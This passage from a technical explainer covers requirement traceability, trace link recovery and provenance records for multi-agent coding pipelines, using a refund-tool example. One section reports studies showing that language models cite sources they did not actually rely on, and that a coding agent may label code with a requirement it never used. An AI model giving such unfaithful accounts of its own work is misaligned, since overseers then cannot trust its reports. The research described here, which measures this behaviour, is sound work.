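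The refund tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner writes, "Probably 500 euros, but let me check with my accountant." If the brief gives the limit as 500 euros, the coding agent cannot tell that the owner was unsure, so it has no reason to wait for the accountant. A requirements ledger should therefore have a status for proposals as well as for active and withdrawn requirements.

### Rules that an agent has worked out for itself

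Agents also learn things that no user told them. An agent building the refund tool might discover that the payment provider reports a settlement twice under certain conditions, and the agent writing the email code would need to know this.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied handovers between agents with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. The limit was long enough to convey the rules, since the designer's notes covered all of them within it and models that received those notes almost always did well.

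All six models did worse in the chain than alone. Over the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 out of 5 points when working alone and 4.12 in the chain, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 alone and 3.77 in the chain. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did only about as well as the single agent had done in its fourth round.

Liu used two more chains to find the cause. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds. In the other, agents still received only a short note, but its writer could read the complete record. Write M for the single agent's score, F for the chain with full records, C for the chain with notes written from full records, and R for the ordinary chain. Then

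M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The terms on the right are the costs of changing the agent, compressing once and compressing repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most, this gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Changing the agent cost nothing, while repeated compression accounted for 70% of the loss.

The 70% figure is probably too high. Liu chose those ten games because the ordinary chain had done badly on them, and some of those poor results were presumably bad luck, so almost any new run would have looked like an improvement. Across all 56 games, notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%, which is a fairer estimate and still a large effect.

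Most facts survived once an agent had written them down correctly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the facts recorded correctly in one note were also correct in the next, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. Liu attributes the missing facts to agents dropping observations they can't yet interpret, so later agents can't combine those observations with their own. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help, probably because the agent writing it had too little evidence to fill it in.

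These games are much simpler than software projects, where the size of the loss may differ. Still, as with documents that go through many rewrites, writing each new brief from the full record is safer than writing it from the previous brief.

### Specifications written in another tool

Sometimes the next agent is a different product, as when a team writes a specification in Amazon's Kiro and builds from it in GitHub Copilot. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the result. Kiro, Gemini and Copilot each built a converter from Oracle's database language to PostgreSQL's, using either its own specification or another tool's. The researchers ran the converters on 1,802 scripts and compared the output with existing PostgreSQL versions of those scripts.

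| Builder | Specification from | Valid SQL | Structural similarity to the reference (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Kiro | 33.7% | 0.21 |
| Kiro | Gemini | 43.5% | 0.31 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 45.5% | 0.69 |
| Gemini | Kiro, first run | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini | Kiro, repeat | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| Copilot | Copilot | 43.5% | 0.26 |
| Copilot | Kiro | 43.4% | 0.55 |
| Copilot | Gemini | 63.0% | 0.51 |

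Working from another tool's specification isn't always a disadvantage. Kiro did better with Gemini's specification than with its own, and Copilot did well with Kiro's specification, though Gemini failed with it. Kiro's specification was much longer than Gemini's (about 1,597 lines versus about 193), but length didn't explain the results.

Grynets and colleagues also tried other ways of reading Kiro's specification. The table gives the percentage of valid SQL.

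| How the builder read the specification | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.0 and 2.3 | 43.4 |
| After rewriting it in its preferred form | 43.6 | 14.1 |
| After summarising it | not tested | 43.9 |
| By retrieving relevant passages | 13.8 | 43.5 |

Rewriting greatly improved Gemini's converter but made Copilot's much worse. Grynets and colleagues consider retrieval the most robust option because it was the only method that no other method beat on both valid SQL and structural similarity for either tool. For Copilot, this holds only because retrieval's share of valid SQL was about 0.1 percentage points higher than direct reading's, a difference of roughly two scripts. Direct reading scored almost twice as high on similarity (0.55 against 0.29), so the result is very weak evidence for retrieval.

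The transfer results are also uncertain. The researchers repeated only the combination that failed, and its two runs failed differently. The output shared many words and symbols with the reference in the first run (a score of 0.68 out of 1) but almost none in the repeat (0.035). A programming fault in each converter could explain this just as well as a misread specification could. Kiro's results from its own specification also varied widely, from 33.7% valid SQL in one experiment to 57.8% in another, after tuning. No other tool received a specification written by Copilot.

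The scores measure how closely the converted scripts resemble the references, so they can't be used to tell which requirements the builders met. A team that changes tools would learn more by running the same acceptance tests on both versions, including a test that requests an 800-euro refund without a manager's approval.

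## Traceability matrices for linking requirements to code and tests

Acceptance tests can reveal a misbehaving refund tool but not a requirement that has no test. To find untested requirements, someone has to record which plan steps, functions and tests serve each requirement. Each entry is a *trace link*, and engineers usually collect the links in a table called a *traceability matrix*.

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) draws on studies of more than 100 practitioners. It distinguishes tracing a requirement back to its origins, before the specification was written, from tracing it forward into the design, code and tests. Most of the problems practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from missing information about origins, which Jarke (1998) describes as the "rationale and sociopolitical context" of a requirement. For the refund tool,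 a ledger entry that cites message 3 as the source of the 500-euro limit traces R2 to its origin, and a note naming the function that enforces the limit traces R2 into the code.

Some industries require trace links. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers must document links from system requirements to high-level software requirements, and from those to low-level requirements, the software architecture and test cases. Low-level requirements must in turn have links to source code and test cases, according to Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) says that standards for cars (ISO 26262) and medical devices (IEC 62304) also require developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification.

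### A matrix for the refund tool

Suppose the agents have produced three plan steps, five functions and four tests:

- Plan steps: check that a refund may go ahead (D1), pay through the accounting service (D2), email the customer (D3).
- Functions: `within_period` (C1), `has_approval` (C2), `pay` (C3), `send_email` (C4), `add_discount_code` (C5).
- Tests: accept a request made on day 12 and refuse one made on day 45 (T1), refuse to pay 800 euros without approval (T2), send no email before settlement (T3), store 19.99 euros as 1999 (T4).

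In the matrix, an x marks a link.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | x | | | x | | | | | x | | | |
| R2 | x | | | | x | | | | | x | | |
| R3 | | x | | | | x | | | | | | |
| R4 | | | x | | | | x | | | | x | |
| R5 | | x | | | | x | | | | | | x |
| R6 | | | | | | | | | | | | |

NASA's software engineering handbook recommends filling in the matrix's columns from left to right as each stage finishes. Readers can then trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a test back to its requirement.

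*Forward coverage* is the share of requirements that have at least one link. For functions it is 5/6, because R6 has none, and for tests it is 4/6, because R3 and R6 have none. *Backward coverage* is the share of items that link to at least one requirement. It is 4/4 for tests but 4/5 for functions, because nobody asked for the discount code in C5.

An empty row or column may not be a fault, so it needs checking. R6 restricts both the tool and the agent building it, so some of the evidence for it will be in the agent's activity log. A function that opens a database connection may serve every requirement without belonging to any one of them. R3 is also hard to trace because it forbids an action. Code can satisfy it by leaving that action out, so its link to `pay` only marks where a violation is most likely.

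### How composition invents links

Pipelines often record links only between neighbouring stages. Let A be the matrix from requirements to plan steps and B the matrix from plan steps to functions. Their *composition* AB links requirement i to function j if at least one plan step k connects them:

(AB)ᵢⱼ = 1 if Aᵢₖ = Bₖⱼ = 1 for some k.

Suppose D1 leads to C1 and C2, D2 to C3, and D3 to C4 and C5. The table compares the composed links with the direct ones above.

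| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | real | invented | | | |
| R2 | invented | real | | | |
| R3 | | | real | | |
| R4 | | | | real | invented |
| R5 | | | real | | |
| R6 | | | | | |

R1 and R2 share step D1, so R1 appears to be linked to the approval check, although that check has nothing to do with the 30-day limit. If someone deleted `within_period`, R1 would still appear to have a function implementing it. Composition also links the discount code to R4, which raises backward coverage to 5/5 and hides the one function nobody requested.

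The number of invented links can grow quickly. A plan step that serves p requirements and leads to q functions produces pq composed links, but only max(p, q) of them may be real. With five requirements and ten functions, as few as 10 of the 50 links may be real. Composition can also miss links. If the plan omits R5 but the coding model stores whole cents by default, the composed matrix shows no link for R5.

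Unlike refinement, the "concerns" relation isn't transitive across a chain of documents. The remedy is to link requirements directly to functions or to split D1 into two steps. A record of what each function was derived from would also help if it identified individual requirements.

### Recovering missing links

Schlathölter cites an experiment by Mäder and Egyed in which developers with up-to-date links between requirements and code did maintenance tasks faster and more correctly. But keeping links up to date takes a lot of work, and AI-written code usually comes without them. Automated *link recovery* is meant to reconstruct the links from the finished requirements and code.

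Researchers score recovery by *precision* (P), the share of proposed links that are correct, and *recall* (R), the share of real links that the method finds. A combined score is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

F1 weights precision and recall equally. F2 gives recall more weight because an analyst can reject a wrong link fairly quickly but may have to search the whole codebase for a missing one.

The oldest methods compare words. The vector space model, for example, represents each document by its weighted word counts and links documents with similar counts. It fails when a requirement and the code use different terms. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "vocabulary mismatch problem". Models trained on known links handle synonyms better, but few projects have enough verified links to train on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues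 used language models to write more training pairs, which improved an established method by up to 27%.

Other systems ask a language model to identify links. LiSSA retrieves the 20 files most similar to a requirement, then asks a model whether each one is linked to it. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) compared LiSSA with older methods on two sets of use cases and Java code. With GPT-4o, LiSSA had an F2 score of 0.63 on eTour, a tourism system, and 0.36 on iTrust, a healthcare system. The vector space model, one of the older methods, scored 0.45 and 0.22, even with its similarity threshold tuned on the correct answers.

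#### One agent or several

A system like LiSSA can't find a link to a file it never retrieved. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, measured this limit on eTour, iTrust and Dronology, a drone control system. The 20 retrieved files included 248 of eTour's 308 real links, 152 of iTrust's 286 and 176 of Dronology's 393. Average recall across the three systems therefore could not exceed 59.5%.

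They then gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time along with the entire codebase. In one version, a single agent listed the linked files. In another, one agent listed the files, a critic challenged the list, and a third agent revised it. In the debate version, one agent argued for including files, another for excluding them, and a judge decided. The narrow prompt asked for links, while the broad prompt told the model to prefer false positives to missed links. The table gives average percentages over the three systems.

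| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA with GPT-4o | narrow | 27.8 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | narrow | 43.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | broad | 30.2 | 55.1 | 46.6 |
| Single agent | narrow | 43.5 | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| Single agent | broad | 17.8 | 80.9 | 46.3 |
| Agent, critic and reviser | broad | 26.9 | 66.5 | 49.4 |
| Debate | narrow | 35.8 | 60.2 | 50.8 |
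| Debate | broad | 24.5 | 71.0 | 49.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues compare their methods mainly with LiSSA on the narrow prompt. When both use the broad prompt, a single agent reading everything finds many more real links than LiSSA, but it also proposes so many wrong ones that their F2 scores are nearly equal. Debate scores three or four points higher than either. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

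High recall can be the wrong goal when looking for lost requirements. With the broad prompt, the single agent proposed about 19 files per requirement, and fewer than one in five of these links were correct. If the code had dropped R5 entirely, the agent would probably still have proposed some file for it, and a single false link is enough to make a row look covered. A useful test would count how often each method proposes a link for the 26 iTrust use cases that have no real links.

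Some errors had recognisable causes. In one file relevant to a use case about visitor feedback, only 30 of the 281 lines concerned that use case. The single agent also relied on file names, which can mislead it in eTour, where `Tourist.java` contains an on-screen form but none of the underlying logic.

#### R2Code and TraceLLM

The system in *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) breaks each requirement into intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and each piece of code into four corresponding parts. A model scores how well the parts match, explains the proposed link, and then checks whether the explanation fits the requirement. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the system had a higher F1 score than the best competing method on all five datasets.

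| Dataset | Best competing method | R2Code |
|---|---|---|
| iTrust | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| eTour | 0.681 | 0.734 |
| SMOS | 0.666 | 0.720 |
| eANCI | 0.706 | 0.759 |
| RETRO.NET | 0.658 | 0.713 |

The average gain is five points. These scores aren't comparable with those of Banerjee and colleagues, because the R2Code version of iTrust has 1,156 real links instead of 286. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. Its cost of 25 cents per correct link on iTrust is based on R2Code finding all 1,156 links, but a recall of 70.5% means it found about 815, at 35 cents each.

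Conditions had the lowest match score of the four parts on iTrust (0.747, versus 0.814 for intent). The model produced these scores itself, so they don't measure accuracy. Still, they suggest that a model can more easily recognise that a function concerns refund periods than confirm that it includes day 30.

In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) studied how the wording of the question affects a model's answer. They tested eight models on four datasets that link requirements or use cases to designs, tests or regulations. One requirement in CM1, an aerospace dataset, was for a component to fill a ring buffer, a way of storing data in a loop. GPT-4o-mini wrongly linked it to a general description of ring buffers. Asking whether the design "directly" fulfils the requirement raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 without reducing recall.

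The best prompt also included statements that the model was a traceability expert and that the documents came from an aerospace system. Its F2 score was 0.70 on the examples used to choose the prompt but only 0.57 on new ones, probably because the prompt had been fitted to too few cases. The set used to choose it may have contained only nine real links, since the recall values of 0.56 and 0.78 match finding five and seven links out of nine.

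#### How the wording of requirements matters

Hey and Frattini looked for 28 supposed defects in the 189 use cases of eTour and iTrust. Sixteen were varied enough to analyse, and 13 of those had at least a weak effect on trace link recovery. Negative statements, long sentences and pronouns referring to earlier text made recovery harder. Implementation details, which textbooks advise against, made it somewhat easier because they brought the wording of the requirements closer to the code.

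Recovery was also worse when the description of one function was scattered over several use cases, and more precise when one use case was linked to many files. However, Hey and Frattini measured both properties by counting real links. A guess is more likely to be correct for a use case with 12 real links than for a use case with one, so part of the higher precision may be due to the number of links alone.

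For the refund tool, this evidence suggests that R3 will be hard to trace because it is a negative statement. R1 and R2 may be easier to trace if they use the same identifiers as the code, as they would with a shared glossary.

### Building the links into the code

ReqToCode aims to prevent links from going missing. A program reads the list of requirements and generates a named code element for each, such as `R1`. Developers or agents refer to that element in the functions and tests for that requirement. If someone withdraws R1, every reference to it produces a warning. After a grace period, the program deletes the element, and any code that still refers to it no longer compiles.

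In a plain matrix, by contrast, someone can delete a function without anyone noticing that the matrix is out of date. ReqToCode's links are explicit, whereas recovered links are guesses that a person has to confirm. But ReqToCode can't force anyone to add a link, and code that never mentions a requirement still compiles. Schlathölter suggests using language models to look for such gaps. He has implemented the method in a tool called Ariadne, which he uses to develop Ariadne itself, but he reports no experiment comparing the method with others.

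A changed requirement is harder to handle than a deleted one. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to validate a sensor's range becomes one to validate its range and unit. The identifier stays the same, so the old code still compiles. ReqToCode can flag the problem because the requirement changed on 18 February, after the code was last edited on 29 January. But under that rule, any later edit to the code would clear the flag, even one that only corrected a comment.

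A requirements ledger could close this gap by giving each version its own identifier. When R2.2 (500 euros) replaces R2.1 (200 euros), the element for R2.1 would produce warnings and eventually stop the code from compiling. Someone would then have to look at the approval check, although they could still change the reference without changing the limit.

### A complete matrix over code that breaks R1

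Suppose someone removes the discount function and fills the gaps in the first matrix. A new function, C6, requests confirmation before the tool deletes a record. Test T5 checks for direct writes to the ledger table, and T6 checks that the tool requests confirmation before deleting.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C6 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | x | | | | | x | | | | | |
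| R2 | | x | | | | | x | | | | |
| R3 | | | x | | | | | | | x | |
| R4 | | | | x | | | | x | | | |
| R5 | | | x | | | | | | x | | |
| R6 | | | | | x | | | | | | x |

Forward and backward coverage are now 100% for both functions and tests. This is the code behind the two links for R1:

```
def within_period(request_day):    # R1
    return request_day < 30

def test_within_period():          # R1
    assert within_period(12)
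    assert not within_period(45)
```

The test passes, but a customer who asks for a refund on day 30 doesn't get one. Both links are correct, because the function and the test do concern R1. A correct link doesn't mean that the code preserves the requirement's meaning, even if a compiler checks the link. Schlathölter describes what ReqToCode guarantees as "structural presence, not semantic correctness".

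An accurate matrix can reveal an omitted requirement, which leaves an empty row, and an unrequested feature, which leaves an empty column. It can't reveal a weakened or distorted requirement, a name that now points to the wrong table, or an extra restriction inside a function that also does something the user requested. Graded entries could record these problems, but someone would have to judge each entry.

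NASA's handbook adds that matrices make people less likely to misinterpret requirements as they refine them. That is plausible when an engineer fills in the cell by reading R1 and `within_period` side by side, because they may notice the missing equals sign. If an agent fills in the matrix by matching names, nobody has compared the requirement with the code. The links still let a reviewer check whether `within_period` correctly implements R1 without first searching the codebase for the relevant function.

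### Repeated audits of linked files

Links between documents also matter after a correction, because changing one file can make another wrong. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes this in AEGIS, a pipeline of seven Claude agents that processes software tickets. Its specification had an instruction file for each agent and one shared file, totaling 7,152 lines and 37 cross-references. Other Claude agents audited the files against a checklist, and someone corrected the defects before the next round.

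| Round | Files read together | Defects found | Mismatched data formats between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

At least one of the 51 defects came from a fix. In round 5, someone removed a setting that switched on a fallback queue, which made a changelog entry about that queue incorrect. The error was caught in the next round. An earlier design change had also left 12 outdated references to the ticket system, the most common type of defect.

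The number of other defects that came from fixes is unknown. Calboreanu suggests that knock-on effects may be why the count rose in rounds 3 and 5. But at the same time, the auditors were switching from reading files one at a time to comparing them, and a model's findings vary from run to run. The study can't separate these causes. Auditing unchanged files several times would have shown how much the counts vary without any fixes.

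The most serious defect appeared in round 8. One agent wrote the field `priority_score`, but the next expected `fix_priority`, so the second agent might have sorted its work incorrectly without any error message. Rounds 6 and 7 had already loaded both files, so two full audits had missed the mismatch unless a fix had just introduced it. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends requiring two in a row.

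A matrix of the 37 cross-references could have reduced the work in each round by listing the passages to reread after a fix. If it had linked the fallback setting to the changelog entry, whoever removed the setting would have known to check that entry. The auditors would still have needed full audits to look for dependencies that nobody had recorded.

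## Data provenance and what each output was derived from

A trace link is a claim that a function serves a requirement, and an agent can add one after the code is finished. *Provenance* is a record of the inputs and steps that produced an output. The shop owner could use it to check whether the coding agent used R1 when it wrote `within_period`, or wrote the function without using R1 and put R1's name above it. The most exact theory of provenance comes from databases, where the text of a query fully determines what it does.

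### Why, where and how

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a row in a query's result. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced the row's existence, and *where-provenance* is the places its values came from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added *how-provenance*, which describes how the query combined its inputs.

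Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate all three with the database of a travel website. Three of its records are:

- t1: the agency BayTours, phone 415-1200
- t5: a BayTours boat tour to Santa Cruz
- t6: a BayTours boat tour to Monterey

A query for agencies with boat tours returns the row "BayTours, 415-1200". Its why-provenance is the two sets {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}, because either set is enough to produce the row. The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone field of t1. The how-provenance is t1·t5 + t1·t6, which means "t1 with t5, or t1 with t6". An older method, lineage, gives only the set {t1, t5, t6}, which doesn't show that one tour would have been enough.

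Provenance depends on how the query is written. In another example from Cheney and colleagues, two queries always return the same rows, but one row has the provenance t under the first and t² + t·t′ under the second, even though the smallest set of input rows that produces it is {t} in both cases. Two functions can likewise behave identically and have different provenance, so a difference in provenance is not evidence of drift.

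### Provenance polynomials

Green and colleagues give each input a variable. They multiply the variables of inputs that a query combines and add the products for alternative derivations, so each output row has a polynomial without subtraction. In their example, the same two records, r and s, contribute to two rows, with the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be wrong, setting r to zero removes the first row but leaves 2s² for the second. A plain list of contributing records would not show this difference because it would be the same for both rows.

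Suppose the refund tool has a function `may_pay`, which checks both the 30-day limit and the manager's approval. An agent can write it from R1 and R2 together, or copy it from a template, t, that already contains both checks. With x1 for R1 and x2 for R2, the function's provenance is

x1·x2 + t.

If the owner withdraws R2, x2 becomes zero:

x1·0 + t = t.

The function still has a source, the template (t). A database row that still has a source should stay. Green and colleagues wanted to know whether this was the case for rows in ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases, where a deletion in one place should remove only the rows that depended on the deleted data. For the refund tool, the remaining t is a warning, because the function still requires an approval that the owner no longer wants.

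If someone deletes the template as well, the expression becomes zero and `may_pay` has no source left. But R1 is still in force, so an agent must write a new function for it. The polynomial shows whether this function has a source, not whether every requirement has a function.

#### The same expression with other values

The variables can also stand for truth values, numbers of copies or events.

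| Question | R1, R2, template | How to read x1·x2 + t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the function still have a source? | yes, no, yes | (R1 and R2) or template | yes |
| How many derivations are there? | 2, 3 and 1 copies | 2 × 3 + 1 | 7 |
| How likely is it that at least one derivation is sound? | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | both requirements sound, or the template sound | 0.86 |

For the last row, R1 and R2 are both sound with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both derivations fail with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, so at least one holds with probability 0.86. Adding 0.72 and 0.5 would give 1.22, which can't be a probability. The calculation assumes that the three sources are independent, which is doubtful for R1 and R2 if one agent took both from the same chat message.

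Green and colleagues proved that one polynomial works for all these uses if the values form a *commutative semiring*, meaning that their addition and multiplication follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Events qualify, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, but their probabilities don't. Evaluating the polynomial gives the same result as running the query on the values directly. With five copies of r and one of s, for example, 2r² + rs is 55, and the query returns 55 copies of that row. The theorem covers queries that select, combine and merge records, but not queries that depend on a record's absence, such as a list of refunds without an approval.

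### The W3C PROV model

Outside databases, the usual vocabulary for provenance is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines four main concepts:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of the plan.
- An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as a coding session does.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happens. Both the coding model and the shop owner qualify.
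- A *derivation* connects an entity to an earlier one that someone transformed, updated or built on.

An output doesn't necessarily derive from everything used while making it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Likewise, a log showing that an agent read all six requirements and then wrote `send_email` doesn't establish that the function derives from R5. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides whether it does.

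Derivations also don't chain automatically. The companion standard, *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013), has no rule that lets software infer "C derives from A" from "C derives from B" and "B derives from A". In January 2013, Paul Groth told a user on the working group's behalf that its members couldn't agree on such a rule because it doesn't obviously hold in some cases. He suggested that users who need chaining define their own stricter kind of derivation.

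The standard does give a counterexample for a related link, which records that one activity passed something to another. Suppose a coding session runs all day, and a test session reads its first draft at noon and finishes. At three o'clock, a planning session sends the coding session a revised plan. Planning informed coding, and coding informed testing, but the tests can't reflect the revised plan, which didn't exist at noon.

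Provenance polynomials can be chained by substitution. If a plan step has the provenance x1·x2 and a function has the provenance "plan step + t", the function's provenance becomes x1·x2 + t. This is exact for database rows, which either exist or don't. But a plan step can lose its approval clause and keep its date limit, and chained derivations can then produce false links, just as composed trace links do. Reliable chains therefore need a separate entity for each version of each requirement at every stage.

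### Records of what agents did

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to workflows that include AI agents. For each call to a model, its software stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. It links these to the tool that made the call, the data that went in, the decision that came out, and the ordinary computing tasks before and after. Recording is automatic once a developer adds one line to each tool and wraps the model in a small piece of code.

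Souza and colleagues demonstrated a provenance record on a workflow for a metal 3D printer. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each decision informs the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. A user who notices a strange decision at layer 2 can trace it back to the exact prompt and response, or forward to the later layers that depended on it. The demonstration imitated the real workflow because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The researchers report no measurement of how often such a record helps someone find an error.

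*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, recommends also storing the model version, any confidence estimate, and the rule that turned the model's output into an action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds retrieved passages, memory items, reasons for tool calls, and messages between agents.

A pipeline can also use provenance while it runs. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) describes a system that consults provenance records to decide which earlier results are still valid and which steps to repeat. If the owner raises R2's limit from 200 to 500 euros, such a system could rerun only the steps that depend on R2. ARC, a system that builds software from long requirement documents, records which code came from which requirement as it works. When its developers switched off this recording, ARC spent more time searching the project for context,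 according to *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026).

None of these records establishes that a particular sentence in a prompt affected the output. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, states explicitly that its "causal links" connect a model call to the tools, decisions and files around it, but do not identify what caused the model to answer as it did.

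### Sources that a model cites but didn't use

A database query uses only certain records, and a reader can work out which ones from the query's text. A language model processes its entire prompt at once, so the only provenance polynomial one can write down with certainty is the product of everything in the prompt, x1·x2·x3·x4·x5·x6 and so on. Under that polynomial, withdrawing any requirement would invalidate every line of code. The polynomial also omits what the model learned in training.

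Asking a model to name its sources may not reveal which ones it used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation can be correct, because the source supports the statement, but unfaithful, because the model did not rely on that source. A model may write an answer first and then look for a passage that fits it, which they call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

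Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

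Citations moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 25 of 864 (3%) on a set based on other web pages. Three models that developers had trained further to answer correctly did no better overall, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven points. The planted words put part of the answer into the new passage, so the result shows that citations follow matching words, but it doesn't show that the originally cited passages went unused.

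In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) used a stricter test. They asked models which sentences of a document an answer came from, then asked the question again with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and just over half the time for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better, but a coding agent that writes `# R1` above a function is also naming its own source, so the comment needs the same kind of check.

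### Removing a requirement and regenerating

A better test of what an output depends on is to change the input:

1. Generate the code several times from the full specification.
2. Remove or alter one requirement in every document the agent reads, and generate the code the same number of times.
3. Run the same tests on all the versions and compare the results.

The effect of the requirement is the share of versions that show the required behaviour with the requirement, minus the share that show it without. Removing R2 from the specification but not from the plan would show nothing, since the coding agent could still read it in the plan. Ten runs of each kind might give these results:

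| Removed | Behaviour tested | With the requirement | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | refuses a request made on day 45 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| R2 | refuses to pay 800 euros without approval | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 |
| R5 | stores 19.99 euros as 1999 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |

A large effect means the behaviour depends on the requirement, but the code can still be wrong. If all ten versions had used `<` instead of `<=` in `within_period`, R1 would still have an effect of 1.0.

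The small effect for R5 is ambiguous. The agent may have ignored R5, or it may have followed R5 but would have stored whole cents anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models on some of the material they later put in the prompt, then using four methods to rank the passages by importance. With Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after training agreed only weakly, scoring 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A passage can therefore seem unimportant just because the model was already trained on its contents. As a polynomial, the provenance of the behaviour is x5 + t, where t is now the model's training.

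Changing a requirement can show whether the agent follows it. If R5 is changed to ask for tenths of a cent and the tool then stores 19.99 euros as 19990, the agent is following R5, even though it would have chosen whole cents without it. Changing R2's limit would likewise expose an agent that always assumes 500 euros, as in metamorphic testing. *Agent libOS* mentions AttriGuard, a security tool that similarly replays a run under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted text.

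In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the model cited the passage every time before it was altered, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited for another sentence. After the change, it cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. The runs with the full specification are essential because, without them, that rate would look like a strong effect of the planted words.

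#### Randomness and cost

Because identical runs can differ, comparing one run with a requirement to one without it proves little, and even ten of each can be too few. If a behaviour appears in 9 of 10 versions with the requirement and 6 of 10 without it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the requirement had no effect. Short answers vary less than whole programs, which can differ in many more ways. When Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran asked the same question 50 times at a temperature of zero, on average at least 97% of the answers had the same meaning.

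Testing all six of the refund tool's requirements with ten runs each takes 70 generations, including ten from the full specification. Testing 200 requirements takes 2,010. For documents of about 9,000 tokens, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran found that removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question once. Their method, BLIP, first discards large blocks that seem irrelevant and then removes sentences in growing batches, checking that the answer stays the same. It costs about as much as answering the question once.

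Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present a method that estimates the effect of removing each part of a prompt, for all parts at once. Under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds to small changes, the number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the prompt's length. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and they tried it only on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. It can measure how likely the model is to repeat a given response, which avoids the randomness of regenerating but measures wording instead of behaviour, so running tests is still better for requirements.

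#### When two sources overlap

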